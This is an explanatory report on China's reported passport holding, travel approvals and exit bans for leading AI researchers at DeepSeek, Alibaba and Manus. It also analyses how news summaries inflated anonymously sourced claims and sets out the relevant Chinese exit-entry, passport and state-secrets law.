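# China's reported passport holding and travel limits on its leading AI researchers

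## Background: exit controls, the Chinese firms and joint AI projects

Exit controls are limits that a state or an employer places on a person's ability to leave the country. Governments have long used them on soldiers, keepers of state secrets, criminal suspects and debtors. Since early 2025, journalists have reported that China is also using them on leading artificial intelligence researchers and founders at private companies. They first reported that officials were advising these people to stay away from the United States, and that employees of one company, DeepSeek, had to hand in their passports. By the autumn of 2026, they had also reported that foreign trips required permission, that the authorities would not let two startup founders leave the country, and that some executives' spouses and children faced limits.

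Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, gives everyone the freedom to leave any country, including their own. It also lets governments restrict that freedom by law where necessary to protect national security, public order or a few other interests. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it. Governments usually defend exit controls under the national security exception. Whether that exception covers an engineer at a private company who knows how to train large AI models is a fairly new question.

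### Four forms of exit control

People use the phrase "travel ban" for quite different things, including the four below, ordered from mildest to most severe.

Travel reporting is a duty to tell the authorities about a foreign trip without needing their permission. For example, employees with security clearances at American defence contractors must file an itinerary with the company's security office before a private holiday abroad. The authorities then know where the person is and can ask questions afterwards.

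Under passport holding, an employer or authority keeps a person's passport and releases it only for approved trips. Nusca noted in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) that the practice has for years affected academics, public employees and executives of state-owned firms in China. It requires no computer system or order to the border police, because a person without a passport can't check in for an international flight. A university office or a personnel manager may keep the passport, and the rule may be only company policy.

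Pre-travel approval requires a person to get permission before each foreign trip. The reviewer considers the destination, dates and purpose, and can refuse. American soldiers, for example, need a commander's signature before spending leave in another country. If someone travels without permission and the border police have their name on a list, the police stop them at the airport. Otherwise, the traveller may be able to leave and face punishment at work on returning.

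An exit ban is an official order, enforced at the border, that bars a named person from leaving the country. Courts in the United Arab Emirates, for example, issue such orders against people who owe money. Unlike milder exit controls, an exit ban applies to one individual, who cannot apply for permission to make a trip and must get the order itself lifted. *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026), a law firm's note for multinational companies, explains that China has recently widened the grounds for these orders to include some breaches of export-control and technology rules.

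This ranking is rough. An employer that holds passports and returns them reluctantly can restrict travel more than an approval office that grants every request. The controls can also be used together, since collecting passports is an obvious way to enforce an approval rule. But evidence of one is not evidence of another, since a company can hold passports without a government order, and a government can require approval from people who keep their own passports.

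Official advice not to travel falls outside all four. A person who ignores it breaks no formal rule. But companies in China depend on official goodwill for licences, contracts and investment, so an executive may reasonably treat advice from a government office almost as an instruction. Even so, someone who has only been advised not to travel keeps their passport and can still leave the country.

### The firms

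Older Chinese exit controls fell mostly on executives of state-owned companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some prominent academics, according to 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that a large part of the Chinese AI elite emerged after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, mainly inside big technology companies or private startups. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) reproduced the passage in Ukrainian. Controls built around state employment would therefore miss many of the most important people in the field. Three private businesses appear repeatedly in the reports.

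DeepSeek is an AI laboratory in Hangzhou, in the eastern province of Zhejiang. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded that trades using computer models. Press reports usually call High-Flyer DeepSeek's parent company. Both are small. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* put DeepSeek at about 130 employees and High-Flyer at about 200 after DeepSeek became famous.

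That fame came from R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had shown one, o1, a few months earlier but had kept the training method secret. DeepSeek's researchers gave a base model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, let it make many attempts at each, and adjusted it to favour the correct attempts. With some further training on written examples, the resulting model roughly matched o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek published the method and let anyone download the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

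Investors noticed the model's low cost as much as its performance. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of the underlying base model used less than $6 million of rented chip time, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. American export controls were keeping the best AI chips out of China at the time. On 27 January 2025, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as traders wondered whether AI would need so many chips.

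All this made DeepSeek's staff valuable. Anyone could download R1 for free, but building the next model took knowledge that the staff held, such as which experiments had failed, how to prepare the data, and how to get so much out of second-rate hardware. DeepSeek's habit of publishing reduces the value of that knowledge somewhat, since a good research team can rebuild a lot from a detailed paper. Few people hold this knowledge. In June 2026 Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, in *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, counted 356 researchers across the company's seven main papers, of whom only 31 had worked on every one. A government that wanted to keep DeepSeek's core knowledge at home would need to focus on a few dozen people.

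Alibaba, also in Hangzhou, is a far larger company that became known for online shopping and now runs one of China's main cloud computing businesses. Its Qwen team has released many models since 2023, most with downloadable weights, and developers around the world build products on them. Reports of travel limits tend to name Alibaba as a whole, but Qwen's researchers are the most likely to be affected because they build the company's most advanced general-purpose models.

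Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks such as researching a market or building a website. The agent launched in March 2025, running on other companies' models. Manus's Chinese founders started the company in China but moved its headquarters to Singapore, and the American company Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. The Chinese government blocked the purchase, as The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* recounted, and eventually made Meta undo the deal.

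### Joint projects, member states and non-member states

In this report, a joint project is a proposed international body in which several states would together develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It would replace or absorb the private laboratories that now do this work. No such body exists yet, but supporters hope that one would end the race between companies and countries and could go slowly where the risks are high.

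States that join the project (member states) would pool money, computing power and staff, and would presumably stop their own companies from training rival models. Non-member states would not have agreed to that limit. Some might have little or no AI industry, while others might have strong laboratories and good reasons to keep them running.

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954, is a misleading model for staffing a joint AI project, though people often compare the two. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public, so a physicist who leaves for another country takes little that CERN wanted to keep secret. A joint AI project would probably want to keep a great deal secret, because part of its purpose would be to stop the most powerful models from appearing outside it.

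When such an agreement takes effect, a member state would tell a private laboratory to end its frontier work. The project would hire some of the staff, but others wouldn't get an offer, wouldn't want to move, or would think the arrangement was a mistake. These people would have spent years learning how to train large models, and their own country would have just made that work illegal. A wealthy non-member state would like to employ them. Inspectors can count chips and security teams can lock up a model's weights, but researchers take their knowledge with them when they leave.

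There is a similar case in nuclear history. In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to enrich uranium with centrifuges through a joint company called Urenco. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the project. At the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the suppliers, and he became a central figure in a programme that produced nuclear weapons. The case shows that one well-placed employee can move a multinational project's technology to a state outside it. Khan took documents as well as expertise, so we can't tell from his case how much damage memory alone can do.

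Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips and the electricity to run them, so an AI researcher who moves to a country without these can't do much there. Expertise also goes out of date quickly because the field changes every few months. The worry is therefore greatest where a non-member already has the computing power and lacks mainly the people, and it is probably most serious in the first year or two after the laboratories close.

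Member states would have several ways to respond. They could hire nearly everyone into the project, which is expensive but simple. They could pay people to stay out of the field for a while, as banks do when a trader resigns. They could make it a crime to pass on certain knowledge but let people travel freely. Or they could use exit controls. A non-member might use exit controls too, because its own researchers might want to leave and join the joint project if it had the best computers and the most interesting work.

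China's recent conduct bears only indirectly on joint AI projects, because its officials have been guarding against the United States and American companies outside any such project. But it is a current example of a major power with a serious AI industry reportedly trying to keep its private-sector researchers' knowledge inside the country.

### Main events, 2025–2026

- 28 February 2025: The Wall Street Journal reports that Chinese authorities are advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States.
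- 14 March 2025: The technology news site The Information reports that some DeepSeek employees have had to hand in their passports.
- 25 March 2026: News organisations report that China has imposed exit bans on two founders of Manus.
- 27 April 2026: The Chinese government blocks Meta's purchase of Manus.
- 26 May 2026: Bloomberg reports, in a story that also ran as Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), that top AI staff at private firms now need approval before travelling abroad.
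- 15 September 2026: Order No. 841, the State Council's Provisions on Exit and Entry Administration, takes effect, with exit bans for people whom the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security, as the news agency AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).
- 28 September 2026: Bloomberg reports that the approval requirement now extends to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives.

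## What unnamed sources told reporters in 2025 and 2026

Most of what outsiders know about travel limits on AI staff at private Chinese companies comes from four news reports. The Wall Street Journal published one on 28 February 2025, and The Information followed two weeks later. Bloomberg published the other two, in May and September 2026. In all four, the people who described the limits were anonymous.

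The four groups of sources each described a different measure. One of the measures came from a company, and the government's role in it is unknown. Later articles often treat the four measures as stages of a single Chinese policy that grew steadily stricter, which may be roughly what happened.

### Advice to stay away from the United States

The Journal cited "people familiar with the matter", a phrase that in newspapers can mean an official, an executive, or a lawyer who has heard about a case from a client. They said Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Timsina (2025) summarised the story for the news agency Reuters in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, and reported that officials worried Chinese experts abroad might give away confidential information about the country's progress, or that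 a foreign government might detain an executive as a bargaining chip.

When China worries about detention, it has in mind the case of Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the telecoms company Huawei. Canadian police arrested her in December 2018 at the request of the United States, and she spent almost three years on bail in Vancouver. The Decoder listed a third worry from the Journal's report, that American companies might acquire valuable Chinese technology.

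Fear of detention would justify limiting only a few prominent people's travel to the United States and countries that might arrest someone on its behalf, while fear of leaks would justify limiting travel by anyone with useful knowledge to any country where they might share it. The Journal reported that officials discouraged executives in AI, robotics and other sensitive industries from visiting the United States and its allies unless the trip was absolutely necessary, which loosely fits both fears.

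Nover (2025) noted in a summary for GZERO Media that there was no official travel ban. The warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, three centres of the Chinese technology industry. One would expect that pattern if the central government had instructed local offices to give the warnings, or if local officials who knew that the leadership cared about AI had decided to be careful.

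The advice had some effect. The Journal reported that the founder of a major AI startup cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 after instructions from Beijing. In news reports, "Beijing" usually means the central government, but in this case the city's own officials were also giving warnings. The Journal also reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris.

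According to the Journal, executives who travelled despite the advice had to report their plans before leaving and, on their return, tell the authorities what they had done and whom they had met. The account they gave on return probably matters more than the itinerary, because it gives officials the names of foreign contacts and makes travellers think twice about each meeting. Executives who met these requirements could still travel.

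### Passports at DeepSeek

Three people familiar with DeepSeek told The Information that company executives had recently barred some employees who worked on AI models from traveling abroad freely (Osawa and Liu, 2025, *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*). Two other people told the publication that the Zhejiang provincial government had begun screening potential investors before letting them meet the company's leaders in person.

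The article therefore reported a company limit on staff and a government limit on investors, with separate sources for each. Osawa and Liu did not describe a government order to seize passports, but a reader who remembers that five people talked about DeepSeek, passports and the government will probably merge the two limits into such an order.

Most readers learned about the passports from summaries of the article. The Verge's *DeepSeek engineers have handed in their China passports* reported that DeepSeek had taken the passports of some key employees. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, was keeping the passports, especially those of research and development staff, so that nobody could leave the country without approval.

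The Verge quoted The Information as saying that the purpose was to protect "confidential information that could constitute trade secrets or even state secrets". A company that guards its trade secrets is protecting its own business, even if its methods are harsh, but state secrets are the government's concern. If managers believed that their model-training methods might be state secrets, they had probably either heard that from an official or guessed that an official would soon say it, and the phrase "could constitute" fits either explanation.

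The choice of method also makes official pressure somewhat more likely. A company that fears losing staff mostly has to fear domestic rivals, and an engineer doesn't need a passport to join Alibaba, which is also in Hangzhou. Holding passports only helps prevent losses abroad. But the managers of a suddenly famous laboratory could also have worried about foreign recruiters without any prompting. The Decoder wrote at the time that nobody had confirmed whether the limits came from management or from the authorities. It also described the number of affected employees as unclear; the company had about 130 in total.

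### Permission from the government, person by person

Fourteen months later, Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, which The Edge Singapore reprinted, described a limit imposed by the state itself. It cited people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because the issue was sensitive. They said government agencies had begun to require approval for overseas travel by people who did advanced AI work and whom the government considered strategically important. According to these sources, officials had already informed some startup founders, researchers and executives at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

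The sources also said that officials were adding individuals to a list according to how important they judged each person to be to the country, rather than only by seniority or employer. Limits on executives at state-owned companies depend largely on the job, and everyone above a certain rank faces them. With a list of individuals, a 27-year-old researcher who knows how to keep a large training run from failing might need permission to travel when the head of marketing does not. Presumably the researcher would also stay on the list after moving to another company.

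According to the same report, some AI engineers in the private sector had for some time been required to report foreign trips to the authorities, though they didn't necessarily need approval. This matches what the Journal described in 2025. The new rule changed a good deal for these engineers, since someone who has to apply and wait may decide that a conference isn't worth the trouble.

Bloomberg said it was unclear how widely the limits would reach across the industry, what level of seniority the authorities had in mind, or which roles they might add. It also did not identify the agencies that granted approval or report how long they took or how often they refused. The severity of the limits depends largely on those last two details. Bloomberg's description would fit an office that approves 98% of requests within two days, which would be a nuisance, as well as one that approves 20% after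 three months, which would block most foreign travel by the people on its list.

The aim was again to keep technology from leaking abroad. Bloomberg's sources said the plan to restrict AI staff wasn't necessarily connected to the blocked sale of Manus to Meta. The Financial Times had already reported that the authorities had barred two Manus co-founders from leaving the country.

Bloomberg's reporters also wrote that Chinese AI companies might find it harder to recruit and keep people, and that engineers with international ambitions might have to choose between staying home and leaving early in their careers. An engineer who expects to need permission to travel at 35 has a reason to leave at 25, before officials consider them important. If many engineers reason this way, China would keep today's leading researchers but lose some of the next generation.

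### Spouses and children

Bloomberg reported in September that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed permission to travel abroad, even for short trips. The government considered these executives' work critical to national security. Government agencies had recently begun telling people in the field about the wider limits, which affected founders of well-known startups and heads of strategically important companies. According to InternetUA, two people said that agencies had already told several specialists that their relatives' travel required approval. The authorities reportedly planned to lengthen the list of those affected over time.

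The stated purpose of the travel limits was to keep key technology, expertise and sensitive information from reaching the United States. 黃 noted in the Newtalk summary that the limits were not a blanket travel ban. Bloomberg's reporters did not know whether the same rule covered the families of everyone on the list.

Limits on family travel seem more likely to be meant to give the executive a reason to return than to protect technical secrets. An executive at a conference in Singapore is probably more likely to come back if the family is still in Hangzhou. A spouse could carry documents or let something slip, but most spouses know little about data preparation, and it isn't obvious how restricting a child's holiday protects a training method. In *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, another article for Newtalk, 吳 (2026) mentioned similar speculation by outside observers, who guessed that officials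 would talk about the families' personal safety while really trying to stop whole households from fleeing. 吳 did not identify these observers, so the idea can be judged only on its plausibility.

*中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language daily Sing Tao (星島日報), cites the newspaper's own source, an executive at a well-known mainland AI chip company. The executive was one of the company's secrecy-bearing staff, people whom Chinese law classes as having access to state secrets. The executive said these staff had faced limits on leaving the mainland for several years and needed strict approval even for a trip to Hong Kong. Their spouses and children could still travel, however, and the children could apply to study abroad as usual.

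This account comes from one anonymous executive at one company, but it is valuable because it didn't come from Bloomberg. It supports the general claim that people in the Chinese AI industry need permission to travel. It also limits the claim about families, because if the executive is right, at least one important company's staff had not yet been affected by the September change. That fits Bloomberg's statement that the rule covered some families and perhaps not others.

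The following table compares the four reports.

| Report | Who set the limit | Who faced it | Form | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, 28 February 2025 | Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang | Leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers | Advice against visiting the US and its allies; travel reporting for those who went | People familiar with the matter |
| The Information, 14 March 2025 | Company executives | Some DeepSeek research staff | No free travel abroad; passport holding | Three people familiar with the company |
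| Bloomberg, 26 May 2026 | Government agencies | Founders, researchers and executives on a list | Pre-travel approval | People familiar with the matter |
| Bloomberg, 28 September 2026 | Government agencies | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives | Pre-travel approval | People familiar with the matter, two of whom said officials had told several specialists |

The order in which these reports were published is at best a rough guide to the order in which the limits began, because reporters may learn of a limit long after it takes effect. The chip executive who spoke to 星島日報 had needed approval for years before Bloomberg's reports appeared. Bloomberg's September report, as relayed by InternetUA, dated the limits on staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek to the start of 2026, months before Bloomberg's May 2026 story. Some of the escalation the table suggests is surely real, since the sources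 for the May story described approval as new for people who had previously only reported their trips.

### How the claims changed in retelling

Most people read only summaries of the original reports, which were behind paywalls. Some of the summaries contained claims that were not in the originals.

The DeepSeek story changed the most. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel*, a South Korean article, first attributes the confiscation to the Chinese government and, two sentences later, to High-Flyer. It relied on a summary by the news site TechCrunch, so the claim was already third-hand. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog named the authorities in its headline, *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees*, and wrote below it that someone had "compelled" High-Flyer to keep the documents. Osawa and Liu had attributed the travel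 limit to company executives. ForkLog's version could be true, but The Decoder, looking at the same report, had considered it an open question who was responsible.

The claim about investors changed in a similar way. Osawa and Liu wrote that one province's government was screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders, but NDTV's summary said the Chinese government was playing a direct role in deciding who could invest. The phrase "national treasure" in the headline came from the journalists' own comparison. Osawa and Liu had written that DeepSeek's fame had earned it a status "akin to national treasure", but the Indian news site Firstpost said Xi Jinping's administration had given DeepSeek that label.

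The inaccuracies in summaries of the Journal's report were mostly in the verb used for what the authorities did. Timsina wrote that they were "instructing" people to avoid the United States. The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel* describes them as "advising" people, and *Tech race* (2025), from the German publisher Table.Media, says they gave orders. The confusion is partly understandable, because the Journal had described both general discouragement and one founder who cancelled a trip on instructions. But a reader of the German version would not have guessed that executives could go if they reported the trip.

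The most consequential errors followed Bloomberg's May 2026 story. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* said the controls had begun at DeepSeek "earlier this year" and that the first passports were surrendered in March, shortly after the release of R1. That was March 2025, so the error made the fourteen-month gap between the two reports look like about two months.

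The same article said, as part of Bloomberg's news, that top engineers across the industry had to surrender their passports to their employers. The Bloomberg text that The Edge Singapore reprinted does not include this claim. It mentions passports in only one sentence, which says that state-owned enterprises are known to hold those of senior executives and Communist Party officials. Bloomberg included this to explain why limits at private companies were unusual. It seems likely that someone at The Next Web combined that sentence with a memory of DeepSeek. Bloomberg sometimes revises its stories during the day, so another version could conceivably have said more, but the reprinted version already has the full set of sources, background and requests for comment.

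The reporting on passport holding at private AI companies concerned DeepSeek, but anyone who relied on The Next Web would believe that Bloomberg had found the practice throughout the private AI industry. Bloomberg had also written that it was unclear how widely the limits applied, while The Next Web suggested that the affected group was growing to several thousand researchers.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* widened the group differently, stating in its opening sentence that "people working in AI at private firms" now needed China's approval. Bloomberg's sources had described a list of individuals, chosen one by one. The Tom's Hardware description covers a very large number of people, most of whom have never trained a frontier model.

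Coverage in September dropped the word "some". Herald Economy's *기술유출 막겠다고 이 정도까지?* (2026), a Korean article, extended the rule to the immediate families of the people who already needed approval, without Bloomberg's doubt about whether it covered them all. 星島日報 ran a headline saying that the families of secrecy-bearing staff needed approval, although an executive in the article, who was one of those staff, said their own family didn't. 吳 cited officials for the purpose of the family rule, whereas 黃, two days earlier, had cited Bloomberg's unnamed sources. A reader of 吳's article could easily think that the Chinese government had announced the policy.

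Some summaries got this right. 정 (2026), in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*, summarises the September report in a few short paragraphs but still specifies that the limit covered some executives' families. Nover's even shorter summary of the Journal's report mentions that there was no ban.

Apart from the wrong date, all these changes made the limits seem more official, wider or harsher than the original sources had described. Ordinary headline writing can explain this, since "China" is shorter than "executives at DeepSeek's parent company" and a ban is more interesting than a duty to ask. Together, though, the errors would lead someone who read only the summaries to believe that the Chinese government was confiscating AI researchers' passports by March 2025. The evidence at that date supported only official advice, travel reporting, and a passport rule of unconfirmed origin at one company.

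### Counting sources

Three people told The Information about the travel limits at DeepSeek. How much more three sources should persuade us than one depends on where each of them learned about the limits. A worked example with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

Suppose that before reading any report you thought there was a 30% chance that a certain company was restricting its researchers' travel. As odds, that's 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Now a source says that the company is doing it. Suppose that a source like this is four times as likely to say so if it's true as if it's false. The rule for updating, which comes from Bayes' theorem, is to multiply the odds by that factor:

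new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing this if it's true ÷ chance of hearing it if it's false)

One source raises the odds from 0.43 to 1.71, a probability of about 63%. If three sources learned about the limit separately, each multiplies the odds by four, giving 0.43 × 4 × 4 × 4, or about 27, a probability of about 96%.

But if all three heard it from the same colleague, the second and third sources add nothing to the first, because they would repeat the claim whether or not it was true. We would then multiply by four only once, which gives 63%. The reporter could truthfully write "three people" in either case.

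Real sources are usually only partly independent. Two of them may have heard the same rumour but also noticed that a colleague had missed a conference. If the second and third sources each multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 4, the probability is about 79%.

Osawa and Liu called their three sources "familiar with the company", so readers can't tell how independent they were. Three people who had each handed over a passport would be close to independent witnesses and unlikely to all be wrong, while three investors who had heard about it from the same manager would be closer to a single source. The two people who described the investor screening were not confirming the passport claim.

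The same reasoning applies to the number of articles. When Bloomberg published its May 2026 story, Reuters summarized it in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026) and rightly warned that it could not immediately verify the report. Articles that only repeat Bloomberg leave the odds unchanged, no matter how many there are.

Agreement between two newsrooms is stronger evidence than agreement between two reports from the same newsroom. In February 2025 the Journal's sources said that executives were reporting their trips to the authorities, and in May 2026 Bloomberg's sources said that some private-sector engineers had been doing this for some time. The two newsrooms probably didn't share all their sources, although Bloomberg's sources could have read the Journal. Bloomberg's two reports support each other less well, because the same reporters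 may have gone back to the same people. If the sources in May had misunderstood what the list was, the sources in September could easily have repeated the misunderstanding.

### Silence from the ministries and the companies

Nobody the reporters contacted confirmed or denied the limits. Timsina asked the White House and China's State Council Information Office, the Chinese government's press office, about the Journal's story, and neither replied immediately. The White House probably could not have confirmed what officials in Hangzhou were telling local executives, but it might have known whether fewer of those executives were applying to visit the United States.

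Bloomberg faxed the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology in May 2026 and received no reply. Representatives of DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond either. The Next Web reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer of large models, had made no public comment by that evening in Beijing. The summaries of the earlier passport story in The Verge, The Decoder and The Asia Business Daily contain no reply from DeepSeek or High-Flyer.

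*China restricts overseas travel for top AI talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, on the news aggregator Ground News, says in its summary that the ministry and both companies declined to comment, rather than that they did not reply. "Declined" implies that they read the question and chose not to answer it, but an unanswered fax may never have been read.

The silence perhaps makes the reports slightly more believable. Chinese ministries normally ignore foreign reporters' questions about sensitive policies, whether or not the reports are true. If a ministry would stay silent 95% of the time when a report was true and 85% of the time when it was false, silence would raise a probability of 63% to about 66%.

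The companies' silence is harder to interpret, because saying nothing is the safe choice in nearly every case. A company that denied a limit the government had requested would be lying to the public about an official matter, and one that confirmed it might reveal something officials wanted kept quiet. A company with no limits would have a good reason to correct a false story about confiscated passports, since the story would damage recruitment. But even that company might not want to announce that its researchers travel freely when the government has been urging caution.

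### How far to trust the sources

The sources' anonymity is not in itself much reason to doubt them. An engineer in China who described a confidential government instruction to a foreign newspaper under their own name would risk their career and possibly prosecution, so we should expect sources to be anonymous even if their accounts are true. A source who is anonymous to readers can still be known to the reporter, who can judge whether the source was in a position to know and ask follow-up questions.

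The reports' restraint also makes them somewhat more credible, because people who invent or exaggerate a story don't usually limit their claims this carefully. The Journal's sources described advice rather than a ban. Bloomberg's sources said that approval wasn't necessarily connected to Manus, although a connection would have made a neater story. Bloomberg also listed several things it didn't know.

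The claims are also fairly simple. People need no special expertise to know that the personnel office has their passport, or that an official has told them to ask before they fly. A source could much more easily misunderstand the design of a chip.

Readers can't examine the motives of unnamed sources. A founder who would rather not attend a foreign conference might use a travel limit as an excuse. A recruiter for a foreign laboratory might want Chinese engineers to feel trapped. Officials might even leak the policy themselves, because hearing about a list they can't see makes even people who aren't on it careful. In that case the core of the story would be true, but the sources would have an interest in making the list seem longer than it is.

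Reporters also hear from an unrepresentative group, because an engineer who flies to a conference in Singapore and returns without incident has no travel restriction to tell Bloomberg about. The reports are therefore much better evidence that the limits exist than that they're common.

Stories that fit what everyone already expects are also risky. Foreign editors know that the Chinese government controls a great deal and worries about AI, so a report of new controls won't strike them as odd. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek, citing 17 anonymous sources, reported that Chinese spies had planted tiny chips on server circuit boards made by Supermicro. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all issued detailed denials. Bloomberg has stood by the story, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips, and many readers still don't believe the report.

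The travel reports are on stronger ground than the Supermicro report was. No company has denied them in detail, at least in the coverage by Reuters, Bloomberg and The Next Web, and they don't depend on a physical object that investigators should have been able to find. The Supermicro case mainly shows that having many sources doesn't prove a report is true.

A better approach is to ask what each source could have known, because the same person can deserve a lot of trust on one point and very little on another. Using the invented numbers again, suppose a DeepSeek researcher says that the company has taken their passport. That might multiply the odds by ten and raise a 30% probability to 81%. If the researcher adds that the government ordered it, they may only be guessing, as their colleagues are. They know who asked for the passport, but they probably don't know whether a provincial official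 had called that manager first. Their second claim might therefore multiply the odds by 1.5 and raise 30% to 39%.

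## What China's written rules allow

An official who tells an engineer to ask before flying abroad either has the legal power to stop the trip or is relying on the engineer not to find out that the power is missing. The engineer usually can't tell which, and neither can a reporter who interviews them. The published rules help show whether the official has that power, because the border police need a legal ground to turn back someone with a valid passport.

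China's legislature, the National People's Congress, and its Standing Committee pass laws. The State Council, the cabinet, adds detail through administrative regulations such as Order No. 841, and ministries issue more detailed rules under those regulations. Few academic studies examine how these texts control departures. Song (2022), in *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China*, described the scholarship as scarce and mostly about bans on citizens who already hold valid passports. Most commentary on the 2026 rules comes from law firms, whose clients want to know how to comply.

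### The national security ground in Article 12

The basic text is the National People's Congress' *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), which took effect on 1 July 2013. Article 3 commits the state to protecting citizens' legitimate right to leave and enter the country. Article 12 then gives six grounds on which a citizen may not leave:

1. They have no valid travel document, or they refuse or evade inspection at the border.
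2. They are serving a criminal sentence, or are a suspect or defendant in a criminal case.
3. They are involved in an unfinished civil case and a court has decided that they may not leave.
4. They have a conviction for a border offence, or another country sent them home for illegal exit, residence or work, and their no-exit period is still running.
5. They "may endanger national security or interests", and the competent department of the State Council has decided that they may not leave.
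6. Some other law or administrative regulation bars them from leaving.

Item 5 matters most for AI researchers. It concerns what might happen in the future, so the person need not have done anything wrong. The law doesn't define "interests", set a standard of evidence or limit how long the ban can last. Its one firm restriction is that the decision must come from a central ministry, not a provincial government, a city office or an employer.

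Item 6 lets the State Council add grounds by regulation, as it did in Order No. 841. A ministry's internal notice is not an administrative regulation, so it can't create a new ground.

Under Article 65, the authority that imposes a ban must inform the border police, and must cancel the ban when the reason for it no longer applies. The article sets no review date, which leaves the same authority to judge whether the reason still applies.

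Article 89 defines leaving the country to include trips from the mainland to Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. A researcher who can't leave the country therefore can't attend a workshop in Hong Kong.

Article 12 does not require ordinary citizens to ask permission before a trip. They show a passport at the border, where officers check it and see whether there is a reason to stop them.

### Who may take a passport

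Article 2 of the National People's Congress' *Passport Law of the People's Republic of China* (2006) forbids any organisation or individual to "illegally hold or detain" a passport. Article 15 lists the bodies that may take one: courts, prosecutors, the police, state security organs and administrative supervision organs. They may do so only when a case requires it, and only from a person involved in that case.

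Private employers aren't on that list. China's Labour Contract Law of 2007 also forbids employers from keeping workers' identity cards or other documents when hiring them. As these rules are written, a company that takes an engineer's passport and refuses to return it is breaking the law.

The company's lawyers would probably reply that it didn't detain the passport, because the engineer handed it over, perhaps under a clause in the employment contract, and the company is keeping it safe. The word "illegally" in Article 2 gives this argument some support. But an engineer who expects to lose a job by refusing has little choice, and the arrangement no longer looks like safekeeping once the company refuses to return the passport on request.

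Articles 17 to 20 of the Passport Law punish people who obtain passports by fraud, forge or sell them, or travel on someone else's, and officials who abuse their position. None penalises an employer that unlawfully holds a passport. An engineer who wanted to complain would get more help from the Labour Contract Law, which lets labour officials order an employer to return documents.

Different rules apply to public employees. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, distinguish an employer's travel approval and custody of documents from an exit ban, because each has its own legal basis and procedure. They write that an official's failure to return a passport to the office safe is generally an internal matter. They define public officials by the work they do and include civil servants and managers of state-owned enterprises, so an engineer who trains language models at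 a private company would not normally count.

If DeepSeek's managers collected passports on their own initiative, as the 2025 report suggested, they had no clear legal power to keep them. Provincial police could lawfully have taken the passports only in connection with a case.

Article 13 of the Passport Law requires the authorities to refuse a passport to anyone whose departure the responsible State Council bodies believe would harm state security or cause serious losses to the state. A researcher whose passport is about to expire could therefore become unable to travel abroad even without an exit ban. Article 6 requires the authorities to explain a refusal in writing and gives the applicant the right to seek a review or sue.

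### State secrets and the people who know them

The State Secrets Law (中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法, 2024) is the only published law that plainly requires approval before travel. Its latest revision took effect on 1 May 2024. Under Article 45, staff whose work involves state secrets need approval from the relevant departments to leave the country. The authorities must refuse if they think the departure would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests.

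Whether the law reaches a private AI laboratory depends on two classifications, one of the information and one of the job.

Under Article 2 of China's State Secrets Law, a state secret must bear on national security and interests, have been classified through the legal procedure, and be known only to a limited group for a limited time. A training method therefore doesn't qualify merely because it is valuable. Article 13 includes secrets in science and technology, so an AI method could qualify. Secrets fall into three grades, which normally last up to 10, 20 and 30 years. DeepSeek can hardly treat the published parts of its R1 method as secret, but an unpublished recipe for preparing data is a plausible candidate.

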